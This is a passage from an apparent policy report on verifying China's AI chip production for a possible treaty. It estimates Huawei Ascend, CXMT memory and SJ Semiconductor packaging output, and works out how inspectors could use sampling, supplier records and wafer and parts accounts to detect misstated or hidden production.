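| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |
| Total | 1.5 million | |

The second row depends on an opening inventory that Epoch AI had to reconstruct. It starts with 13 million stacks and assumes that Huawei received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together contain 6.08 million stacks. If $s$ is Huawei's share of the stockpile and $y$ is the proportion of packages that work, the number of 910Cs it could still make, in millions, is

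$$C = \frac{13\,s\,y - 6.08}{8}$$

If $s$ and $y$ are both 80%, the answer is 280,000. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it assumes HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving more of the old stock for 2026.

This remainder is very sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. A Huawei share of 70% would cut it from 280,000 to 150,000, and a share of 90% would raise it to 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten points would have the same effect. If China had stockpiled only 10 million stacks, Huawei would have had enough left for 40,000 processors.

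The smuggling figures are even weaker. Epoch AI assumes that CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above its usual level came from HBM sales at $15 a gigabyte, and that 80% went to Huawei. It calls the result "highly speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

Epoch AI gives its overall uncertainty in computing power, not number of processors. Its median estimate is that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, rising to 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals. These percentages can't be converted into a range for the 1.5 million units because they also reflect uncertainty about Nvidia's output and the mix of chips. The 1.5 million total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship, but this is weak confirmation because half of the total comes from Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR.

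More recent reporting casts doubt on the supply of Chinese HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping it without naming a source. If CXMT and XMC did not supply enough for 240,000 processors, either Huawei made fewer processors or more of the memory was foreign.

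Even if every row is right, China could truthfully declare several different totals. It would have assembled 1.5 million processors. About 1.07 million of them, the two 950 models, would contain dies that Epoch AI expects to come mainly from SMIC. About 990,000 would have Chinese memory of some kind, but only 240,000 would have Chinese HBM. A treaty requiring a count of "AI chips produced in China" would let the declaring government choose which total to report.

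### Two ways to misstate the origin

A government could pass off new production as old stock by overstating the stockpile. Suppose an agreement limits new dies but lets Huawei use up its stockpiled TSMC dies. Huawei has 500,000 left but declares 900,000. SMIC then secretly makes 400,000 dies of a compatible design, and Huawei records them as withdrawals from the stockpile. Huawei gains 200,000 910Cs, and at the end of the year the warehouse stock matches the records. Outsiders would have little basis to object, because the 400,000 overstatement is less than half the gap between public estimates of the original TSMC stockpile.

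China could instead overstate its production by counting processors made with stockpiled foreign dies. Suppose an agreement capped each country's future output at its 2025 level, and SMIC had supplied the dies for only 200,000 of the 805,000 processors Huawei shipped. If the government declared all 805,000 as Chinese production, China's limit would be about four times as high as it should be.

A company or analyst can count stockpiled foreign parts as Chinese production without intending to deceive anyone. The production plans that Bloomberg reported for 2025 and 2026 include dies Huawei already had in inventory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs under "homegrown compute", although many of them contain foreign parts.

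An inventory limited to the chipmakers could also miss stock that their customers hold. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei asked prospective buyers of its planned Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. HBM stacks in a cloud company's warehouse would not appear in Huawei's accounts, but could be built into AI processors as soon as the cloud company sent them for packaging.

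### Evidence that would separate old parts from new

Stockpiled parts are easiest to rule out in the newer processors. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, whereas the TSMC dies measure about 665, so Huawei can't claim that a 950 came from the TSMC stockpile. Epoch AI also notes that the stockpiled memory doesn't suit the 950DT, because those stacks hold 16 gigabytes and the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks. Confusion between Chinese and stockpiled parts is therefore most likely with the 910B and 910C.

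For those, inspectors could take samples apart and look for the differences between TSMC's process and SMIC's. They would need far more samples than a commercial teardown uses. If $n$ randomly chosen processors all contain TSMC dies, the share with SMIC dies could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If three randomly chosen processors all have dies from the same manufacturer, up to 63% of the total could still have dies from another, at 95% confidence. A sample of 59 lowers that limit to 5%. If production is mixed, a random sample of 400 would give SMIC's share to within about five percentage points, or 40,000 processors out of 800,000. The method can't distinguish an SMIC die made before the agreement from an identical one made afterwards.

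Date codes could help distinguish Chinese production from stockpiled foreign parts, but inspectors would have to read the right ones. The code on the outside of a package usually gives the week of assembly, so a processor assembled in 2026 from a die made in 2024 would carry a 2026 date. To date the die itself, inspectors would need the factory's wafer records or an identification number stored in the die. For HBM, the industry standard provides a register in each stack for the manufacturer, the year and week of manufacture, and a serial number. A Samsung stack made in 2025 could not have come from the 2024 stockpile.

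The Chinese side could falsify its own codes and records, so the best check is foreign suppliers' sales records. TSMC knows how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo. At 80 whole dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would require at least 36,000 wafers, and TSMC's test data could narrow the estimate of how many dies worked. Samsung could compare the serial numbers of sampled stacks with its sales. These records would set a ceiling on how much old stock Huawei could plausibly claim, but they would not show how much it had already used. They also cover only the sale to the first buyer, and neither company has an obvious reason to volunteer records that might expose it to penalties in the United States.

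## CXMT's output of high-bandwidth memory

Once Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign HBM, every processor it builds with HBM will need Chinese or smuggled memory. CXMT is the most likely Chinese supplier. It was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global revenue (Reuters, *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). But it has sold very little HBM. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 out of 350,000 by the end of 2026, so an inspector would still be looking for a small part of CXMT's production.

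### Making and counting a stack

HBM starts as DRAM wafers, but its dies have a special layout with room for thousands of vertical connections called through-silicon vias. Later steps turn these dies into stacks, and each step leaves something that can be counted.

| Step | What the factory does | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Builds memory circuits on a wafer | Wafers started, by die design |
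| Vias | Etches deep holes and fills them with copper | Wafers that pass through the via machines |
| Die testing | Finds the dies that work | Good dies and rejects |
| Thinning and cutting | Grinds the wafer to tens of micrometres and cuts it up | Thinned wafers |
| Stacking | Bonds eight or twelve memory dies onto a base die | Base dies used |
| Final testing | Checks the whole stack | Working stacks, by height and capacity |

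The base die carries data between the memory and the processor. Each stack needs exactly one, whatever its height, so counting base dies is a good check on the other figures. If a plant used 1.2 million base dies and declared 1 million working stacks, it should be able to account for 200,000 failures.

Some of these steps may happen outside CXMT. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for vias and stacking, which the established memory makers do themselves. In that case, an inspector at CXMT's gate would see only wafers leaving and would have to follow them to another company's plant to count stacks.

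### From wafers to stacks

The number of working stacks is

$$S = \frac{W \times N \times Y_d \times Y_s}{L}$$

where $W$ is the number of HBM wafers, $N$ the dies on each wafer, $Y_d$ the share of dies that work, $Y_s$ the share of stacks that work and $L$ the number of memory layers in a stack.

For CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of dies and 70% of stacks work. They give no number of dies per wafer. If the die measures 120 square millimetres, an assumption close to the footprint of a standard stack, a wafer holds about 528. Of these, 185 work, which is enough to assemble 23 stacks, and 16 of the stacks pass the final test. Three levels of HBM production would then give the following:

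| HBM wafers a month | Working stacks a year | Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.97 million | 120,000 |
| 30,000 | 5.8 million | 730,000 |
| 60,000 | 11.6 million | 1.46 million |

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. By the formula, that takes an average of 10,300 wafers a month, about a third of the rate that Wang and colleagues expect by the end of the year.

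The two forecasts are consistent once production time is included. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished processor, so only wafers started by the end of July count towards 2026. If CXMT started 5,000 HBM wafers a month from August to December 2025 and then increased steadily towards 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, about 111,000 wafers would be ready in time, enough for 1.8 million stacks. With a die of 150 square millimetres, which is plausible for a company with a less dense process, the total falls to 1.4 million.

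Both forecasts come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The forecasts still show how much a declaration's wording would matter. When Epoch AI treated the wafer figures as year-end rates and allowed for the five-month lag, its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM fell to a quarter of its earlier value.

Patel and colleagues convert their figure of 2 million stacks into 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C takes eight stacks, so 2 million stacks would make 250,000 processors, and 300,000 processors would need 2.4 million stacks. Neither estimate allows for failed packages. If a fifth of the packages failed, 2 million stacks would make only 200,000 processors. The newer Ascend 950DT takes four stacks, so the same memory could supply 500,000 of those before failures, if each stack held the required 24 gigabytes.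 Estimating processor output from a declared number of stacks therefore also requires knowing their capacity.

Yield adds more uncertainty. Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield for HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. Reuters defines yield as the share of chips that meet specifications, which could cover the whole process or only the dies. A wafer would produce 13 to 20 eight-layer stacks in the first case, and 9 to 14 in the second if 30% of the stacks then fail. CXMT could also nearly triple its output by matching SK Hynix's yield, without starting more wafers.

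Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad bond can ruin all the dies in the stack. If all eight bonds in an eight-layer stack succeed 70% of the time, each bond succeeds about 95.6% of the time, and a twelve-layer stack works only 59% of the time. The same wafer would then give nine working twelve-layer stacks instead of 16 eight-layer ones. Each would hold 50% more memory, but the wafer's total memory would fall by about a sixth.

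### Conflicting reports about 2026

According to press reports, CXMT plans to devote 20% of its capacity, about 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect half that by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027.

Reports on the product itself were much less optimistic. Around the middle of 2026, Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT was struggling with HBM3 and had delayed it to the second half of the year. According to Korean reports from about that time, HBM3 was still in testing. In June, Wang and colleagues also thought that CXMT was having trouble supplying eight-layer HBM3 consistently, and saw a growing chance that the company would skip to HBM3E.

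The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing it and that CXMT planned to expand production in 2027.

Reuters reported more cautiously on 28 October that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One source said that in tests the samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT did not respond to Reuters' questions. A month later, Downing reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

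The reports conflict partly because they describe different things. The figure of 60,000 wafers is a plan and the figure of 30,000 is a forecast, while "small quantities" in August may have meant samples that customers were testing. A factory can also start thousands of wafers for development without producing any stacks that customers will buy.

But the wafer estimates are hard to reconcile with the autumn reports. At the yields Wang and colleagues assume, even 5,000 wafers a month would give about 80,000 working stacks a month, which is a lot for a company still sending out samples in October. CXMT probably made far fewer than 2 million stacks in 2026. Limited production that began in November or December would also come too late to add many processors to the year's total.

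### Is HBM a ceiling on Chinese AI chips?

Analysts began to treat HBM as the limit on AI chip production because the other main part, the processor die, looked less scarce. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not to give it more access to TSMC or lithography machines. Later price increases also suggested that memory was the limit. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

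If every AI processor needed HBM, inspectors could count stacks at a few plants to estimate the maximum number of processors that could have been made, without having to establish SMIC's yield.

The main problem with this approach is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 and probably uses no HBM. A purported photograph of the chip shows what look like memory modules, too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. It was in mass production early in 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. This is good circumstantial evidence, but Epoch AI acknowledges that CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei, possibly a hybrid with HBM. If so, a treaty would need to define HBM by its bandwidth or construction, because the manufacturer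 could choose what to call its memory.

Because of its slower memory, the 950PR is better suited to processing a prompt to an AI model, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than to generating the answer, which requires fetching the model's parameters from memory again and again. Huawei seems to have found a use for slower memory by splitting the work between two kinds of chip, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same processor dies, so an agreement that measured computing power by arithmetic speed would count them about equally.

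Smuggled memory also gets around the ceiling and would not appear in any figure for Chinese production. According to Wang and colleagues, it was still reaching China in mid-2026 through offices or partners in third countries, and inside partly assembled modules. Reuters' sources said HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Such prices would discourage a commercial buyer more than a government.

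Other Chinese companies may also be sources of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. It expects Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. YMTC, which makes flash memory, already joins chips with direct copper connections, a technique that could help with future memory stacks. A declaration that covered only CXMT could therefore be accurate but omit several producers.

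HBM production therefore limits how many processors with fast memory China can make from its own supply, but not the total number of AI processors it can make.

### Lines that can switch

CXMT could also raise its HBM output by moving wafers from ordinary DRAM, since the same factories can make both kinds of die. Moving one per cent of 350,000 wafers a month, or 3,500, would produce about 680,000 stacks a year at the yields above, enough for 85,000 910Cs or 170,000 950DTs before packaging failures. CXMT could report its total wafer starts accurately and still hide those stacks by recording the wafers as DDR5, the standard memory for servers and PCs.

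CXMT has to choose HBM when it starts a wafer, because a finished DDR5 die has no room in its layout for the through-silicon vias that HBM needs. It therefore can't convert stockpiles of ordinary DRAM into HBM. If it switched wafers to HBM today, the memory would reach finished processors about five months later.

Switching also takes extra equipment. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT had not yet built out the tools to convert its ordinary lines, but they considered it inevitable that it would. According to Epoch AI, US controls on this equipment cover the tools that fill vias and the via etchers made by America's Lam Research, but not the via etchers made by Japan's Tokyo Electron. Machines that cut the thinned wafers into dies face no controls.

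The capacity of through-silicon via equipment is a better guide to CXMT's potential HBM output than total wafer capacity. If all the via machines at CXMT and its packaging partners could process only 40,000 wafers a month, CXMT could not make HBM from more than that, however many DRAM wafers it started. Inspectors would need to allow for other uses of the equipment, because the largest server memory modules can also contain vias.

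For now, CXMT has commercial reasons to keep its HBM output small. Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, at much higher margins. But they expect HBM production to reach 100,000 wafers a month in 2028, partly because the government wants more of it. A change in policy could therefore lead CXMT to make more HBM even when its commercial interests favor ordinary DRAM.

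The 950PR makes the boundary even less clear. If its memory is a form of LPDDR, CXMT can make it on ordinary production lines without converting them. A declaration would then have to show which customers bought the LPDDR and how much of it went into AI processors.

### What CXMT's listing documents disclose

CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, according to its listing announcement. The draft prospectus it filed in December 2025 gives neither a wafer count nor a yield in its account of capacity and output. It reports only the share of capacity that CXMT used, which was 85.45% in 2022, 87.06% in 2023, 92.46% in 2024 and 94.63% in the first half of 2025. Readers cannot calculate wafer output from these percentages without knowing the total capacity.

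CXMT's purchases give an indirect measure of its production. The prospectus states how much CXMT spent on blank silicon wafers for production and how their average price changed. Adjusting the spending for the price changes shows that CXMT bought almost twice as many wafers in 2024 as in 2022. In the first half of 2025, it bought wafers at a rate 12% lower than in 2024, but electricity at a rate 30% higher. CXMT may have been using up stored wafers, or newer processes may need more power per wafer. An inspector with a few invoices showing the actual price could convert the whole series into numbers of wafers.

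The documents also help to test outside claims. TrendForce relayed reports that CXMT's DDR5 yield had reached 80%. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* cited DigiTimes as putting it just above 50%, with no sign of volume shipments by July 2025. But the prospectus lists DDR5 as in mass production at the end of June. Sales of the DDR family were 4.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, although CXMT had stopped making its own DDR4 around the end of 2024. Some of those sales may have been old DDR4 stock, but DigiTimes was probably wrong about the shipments. The yield remains unknown, and a 30-point disagreement over a mass-market product is a reason to be cautious about any outside estimate for HBM.

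Wang and colleagues found that CXMT's prospectus does not mention HBM. The main research projects it lists concern DDR5 and successive generations of LPDDR. Reuters' sources, however, said that CXMT had begun developing HBM3E as early as 2024.

CXMT's revenue figures suggest that it sold little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the first half of 2025, DDR and LPDDR brought in 97.6% of its main business revenue, while "other products and services" brought in 371 million yuan, or about $52 million. Even if all of that $52 million came from HBM, CXMT would have sold only about 215,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes at $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory. Revenue figures don't count free samples or any stacks that CXMT made but did not sell.

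The money from the share sale is harder to trace. The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory* reports that CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan. The prospectus assigns 29.5 billion of it to upgrading production lines, improving DRAM technology and researching future DRAM, with no project for HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT closes up 466 percent in Shanghai debut* reports that CXMT has described the other 28 billion or so only as working capital. The Investor suggests that CXMT may not be ready to make HBM profitably, or may be betting on ordinary DRAM while its Korean rivals concentrate on HBM. In either case, the working capital could pay for HBM equipment.

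CXMT's prospectus is a useful but incomplete starting point for checking a list of its plants. It gives addresses and floor areas for the company's buildings, including a 329,000-square-metre chip factory in Hefei. But it identifies at least five subsidiaries and CXMT's largest suppliers only by letters, such as "Company A". Inspectors would have to learn what each of those subsidiaries does before they could accept CXMT's list of plants as complete.

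## Packaging plants that join processors to memory

AI developers can't use SMIC's dies and CXMT's memory stacks until a packaging plant has joined them. Inspectors could count China's finished processors as they left these plants, without having to estimate a yield, but the count would miss processors from any plants the inspectors didn't know about.

### From dies to a finished processor

HBM needs thousands of connections to the processor, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry. The plant therefore places both on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging, because the dies sit side by side on another piece of silicon. The order of steps varies, but a typical sequence is:

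1. The plant plates tiny metal bumps onto the processor wafer. A single die can have hundreds of thousands of them, as little as 20 micrometres apart, according to SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of China's leading company in this field.
2. A tester touches each die with fine needles to find the ones that work, and a saw cuts up the wafer.
3. Machines place the good dies and the HBM stacks on a second wafer, which holds the interposers, and bond them to it.
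4. The plant seals the parts in resin, grinds the back of the interposer wafer to expose its copper connections and cuts it into units.
5. Each unit goes onto a larger base that connects it to a circuit board, and then through a final test.

Step 2 matters to a verifier because it measures yield, which SMIC does not publish. SJ Semiconductor sells wafer testing both separately and as part of packaging. If it tests SMIC's AI wafers, its records contain a second copy of the yield figure, which would be the easiest figure for SMIC to falsify.

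Counting the working processors directly at the end of the packaging line, after the final test, avoids the yield problem.

### SJ Semiconductor

SMIC and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor as a joint venture in Jiangyin, near Shanghai. SMIC sold its 55.87% stake for $397 million in 2021, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a brokerage digest of SJ Semiconductor's prospectus. SJ Semiconductor was China's fourth-largest packaging and testing company in 2024, according to a Gartner ranking cited in The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). But it earned about 85% of the mainland's 2.5D packaging revenue that year and, TrendForce reports, about 8% of the world's.

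The 85% share makes SJ Semiconductor the obvious company to inspect first. But the share is based on revenue, so it would exclude any line that Huawei ran solely for its own use.

SJ Semiconductor has no controlling owner. Its listing announcement of April 2026 puts the largest shareholder, an industrial fund in the city of Wuxi, at 10.89%. The announcement also shows that the company depends on one unnamed customer, whose share of sales rose from 41% in 2022 to 74% in the first half of 2025. That customer is likely Huawei, judging by Sherri Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*.

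Even if the customer is Huawei, its purchases don't show how many AI processors it received. It spent about 2.36 billion yuan at SJ Semiconductor in the first half of 2025, while the company's multi-chip packaging, the category that includes 2.5D, brought in 1.78 billion yuan from all customers. The customer must therefore have spent at least 580 million yuan on other services, such as bumping and testing phone chips.

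Revenue could still help to settle the dispute over Huawei's 2025 output. If all 1.78 billion yuan came from Ascends and Huawei made half the year's processors in those six months, the forecast of 805,000 processors by Patel and colleagues implies a fee of about 4,400 yuan ($620) each. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 implies 17,800 yuan ($2,500). Both fees would change if some of the revenue came from other customers or if other companies packaged some of the Ascends, but an inspector could quickly tell from a few invoices which was closer.

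SJ Semiconductor's latest results are harder to reconcile with outside estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei's production to rise from 800,000 processors in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue in the first half of 2026 grew only 2.6% from a year earlier. The increase in production may have been planned for later in the year, since Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. The 950PR, already in mass production, may also need cheaper packaging because it probably has no HBM. SJ Semiconductor mentions a tight supply of key materials for multi-chip packaging, which may have limited its output. Huawei may also have moved work to other plants, in which case the 85% share from 2024 is already a poor guide to where inspectors should go.

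SJ Semiconductor discusses its half-year business in terms of revenue and does not give the number of packages or wafers. Its accounts are also unlikely to show stored dies, because it charges a fee to process wafers that its customers supply, and any dies in its storerooms would normally belong to someone else.

### Other packagers

JCET and Tongfu are larger companies but have a smaller known role in AI processors. The state-owned group China Resources has controlled JCET since 2024. Tongfu has long packaged processors for the American designer AMD, so inspectors there would have to protect a US company's secrets as well as Chinese ones. SJ Semiconductor's listing announcement names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian among the rivals investing in multi-chip packaging. SJ Semiconductor's mainland competitors together had only about 15% of 2.5D revenue in 2024, but JCET and Tongfu can afford to catch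 up, with net assets of 27.6 billion and 14.7 billion yuan respectively at the end of that year.

JCET and Tongfu may also stack CXMT's HBM, and CXMT was setting up its own HBM packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. A stacking plant produces memory, so its output should not be counted as finished processors. A company that both stacks memory and packages processors would have to declare the two separately.

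Huawei's own packaging is the least visible. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei wants to own packaging as well as logic and memory production, but this ambition doesn't identify a site for inspectors to visit. Huawei also works through companies it partly owns. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the research firm Kharon that Huawei can fund start-ups and then serve as their main customer.

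One such company, Maxone, makes the needle assemblies used to test wafers. Huawei's investment arm owns 6.4% of it, and Maxone identifies its largest customer only as "B Company", which is widely assumed to be Huawei's chip-design unit, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *China's Maxone steps into the global probe-card elite with IPO approval*. Such listing documents give an inspector useful financial detail about a supplier but omit the customer name the inspector most needs.

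### Why a capacity figure says little

陈 and 李 report that SJ Semiconductor plans to add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging capacity. In 2.5D packaging, a "wafer" usually means one that carries interposers, so the number of processors it represents depends on the size of each interposer.

If a processor with two large dies and eight HBM stacks needs an interposer of 2,500 square millimetres, about 15 fit on a wafer by the dies-per-wafer formula, and the new lines could package 240,000 processors a month. That interposer would be close to the largest silicon one SJ Semiconductor makes, which is about three times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A processor with half the silicon might need 1,250 square millimetres, and the same lines could package about 600,000 a month. The company has also developed a process for packages twice as large as its biggest current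 ones. Only four or five of those would fit on a wafer, which would reduce the monthly total to roughly 70,000.

The 16,000 wafers may not all be for AI processors either. They cover both 2.5D packaging and a form of 3D packaging that SJ Semiconductor uses for phone and watch processors. The same project would add capacity to make bumps on 80,000 wafers a month, and bumps go on chips for phones, cars, memory and networks as well as AI. A government could honestly declare all of this as advanced packaging capacity while revealing almost nothing about how many AI processors the project could finish.

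The declared total could also be wrong if companies split the work. One company might make the bumps, a second join the dies to the memory and a third do the final test. If each declared the processors it had worked on, the total would be three times the true number, but if each considered itself a subcontractor and left the declaration to the others, the total would be zero. The simplest rule would assign each processor to the plant that joins its dies to the interposer, and require that plant to report the results of the final test, even if another company ran it.

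### One month's balance

A hypothetical plant makes a single product, a processor with two dies and eight HBM stacks. For simplicity, the dies arrive already tested and cut. The plant starts 80,000 packages in one month.

| | Processor dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| In store at the start | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Received | 170,000 | 640,000 |
| Damaged before assembly | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Used in 80,000 packages | 160,000 | 640,000 |
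| In store at the end | 59,000 | 98,000 |

Of the 80,000 packages, the plant ships 70,000 and rejects 8,000 after the final test. The number still on the line grows by the other 2,000. Dies and stacks can be counted individually, so the plant's records should account for every one.

The table below assumes that somebody cheats, that inspectors know from the suppliers how many declared parts the plant received, and that they can count what is in storage.

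| What happens | Dies missing | Stacks missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 finished processors leave undeclared | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 loose dies leave undeclared | 10,000 | None |
| The plant ships 5,000 good processors and records them as rejects | None | None |
| SMIC sends 10,000 undeclared dies to a hidden packaging plant | None | None |
| 10,000 dies and 40,000 stacks arrive off the books and leave as 5,000 processors | None | None |

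The balance reveals the first two, and the ratio of missing parts suggests what happened to those parts. If four memory stacks are missing for every missing die, the parts were probably assembled into finished processors. If only dies are missing, they were probably stored loose or sent to another plant that has its own memory.

If a plant reports good packages as rejects, its parts count still balances. As with SMIC's rejected dies, inspectors would have to count the rejects themselves, and they would find 8,000 instead of the declared 13,000. They would also need to monitor the genuine rejects, because a package can fail from a single bad connection, and its memory stacks may still work. The 8,000 failed packages contain 64,000 stacks. If workers could recover half of them, they would have enough for another 4,000 processors.

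The hidden packaging plant and the off-the-books deliveries are more serious, because nothing at the declared plant is out of balance. Inspectors there might notice the 5,000 extra processors from interposer use or test records, but they would need SMIC's figures to find dies that went elsewhere. If SMIC had understated its yield to hide those dies, its books would still agree with the packaging plant's.

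### Whether to put the main count here

A processor is first joined to its memory during packaging, and in 2024 one company did most of China's known 2.5D packaging. For the known plants, counting packaged processors would be more accurate than any estimate from wafers. It would also include processors made from stockpiled TSMC dies and Samsung memory, which a count at Chinese wafer factories would miss.

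But a packaging line is much easier to duplicate than a wafer factory. SJ Semiconductor has budgeted 8.4 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion, for a project to process 16,000 packaging wafers and 80,000 bump-making wafers a month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on wafer-making equipment in 2024 alone. A hidden line that packaged 5,000 large processors a month would need about 330 interposer wafers a month, or 2% of the project's planned capacity. A proportional share of the budget would be about $25 million. The actual cost would be higher, since even a small line needs at least one of each machine, but it would be trivial for a government that wanted 60,000 undeclared processors a year.

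The skills are also spreading. Silicon Integrity, a packaging company founded in 2020, already includes 2.5D and 3D processes in its business, according to The Bamboo Works' *Semiconductor firm Silicon Integrity Semiconductor applies for HK listing*. Most of its revenue still comes from ordinary packages, so this is weak evidence that a newcomer could join dies to HBM at a good yield, but it does suggest that a list of capable companies would quickly go out of date.

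A count of finished processors also misses dies in storage. The invented declaration leaves 2.1 million dies left over, and SJ Semiconductor's planned lines could package that many stored dies in less than five months once the memory was available.

These objections are strongest if inspectors count only at packaging. A hidden packaging line is cheap to build, but it still needs dies, which must come from a wafer factory or a stockpile. The 5,000 processors a month would use 10,000 dies that someone had left out of another record. The best arrangement is therefore to count finished processors at packaging and use wafer and die records to set an upper limit on how many could exist elsewhere. If inspectors had access to only packaging plants or only wafer factories, wafer factories would be better for finding undeclared production, though the estimate of finished processors would be much rougher.

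The number of packages will also become a poorer measure of computing power. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. China could then declare the same number of processors in 2028 as in 2026 despite having produced several times as much computing power. The declaration would therefore need to state the number, size and type of dies in each package.

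## How inspectors could test the figures for a declared plant

To check a count of finished processors at the packaging plants, inspectors need a reliable figure for dies, which has to come from the wafer factories. Suppose China declares a factory that starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month, all for an AI die of 400 square millimetres. Inspectors could test the declaration in five steps. They would take an opening inventory, keep an account of the wafers, compare that account with the factory's logs, send some dies away for teardown and count what leaves the building.

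### The opening inventory

Nuclear inspectors also begin with a list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how a nuclear facility gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, a list of all the nuclear material on site by type, quantity, location and form. The agency then compares the list with its inspectors' measurements. A chip factory's list would cover blank wafers, wafers in process, finished wafers and scrap.

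Most of the wafers on the list would still be in production. If each wafer spends three months in the factory, about 60,000 are there at any time, in some 2,400 carriers of 25 wafers each. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites an IAEA estimate that checking the stock of a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and notes that facilities tend to shut down for the check. A chip factory can't easily stop, because some half-finished layers spoil if they wait too long for the next step. Inspectors would instead ask for the position of every carrier at one moment and go straight to a random selection. They would need to be quick, because a factory that had marked two wafers with the same serial number could present either as the declared one, provided the inspectors never saw both at once.

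### The wafer account

From then on, the inspectors can keep a running account:

$$\text{in process at start} + \text{started} = \text{shipped} + \text{scrapped} + \text{in process at end} + \text{unaccounted for}$$

An invented month might look like this:

| | Wafers |
|---|---|
| In process at the start | 60,000 |
| Started | 20,000 |
| Shipped | 19,000 |
| Scrapped | 800 |
| In process at the end | 60,000 |
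| Unaccounted for | 200 |

The missing 200 wafers are 1% of the month's starts. They would fill eight carriers and weigh about 26 kilograms. With 143 whole dies on each wafer and a yield of 38%, they hold about 10,900 good dies. That is enough for more than 5,400 two-die processors a month, or 65,000 a year, if enough memory is also available.

In parts of the nuclear industry, a 1% discrepancy would be unremarkable. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles it as a solution or a powder, so staff have to calculate the quantity from volumes, concentrations and weights, and some of it sticks to the pipes. If such a plant extracts eight tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than it should have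 extracted. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste and poor estimates.

Wafers are easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually. Each has a machine-readable serial number, usually marked by laser. The account should therefore balance exactly, and inspectors could demand an explanation for even one missing wafer.

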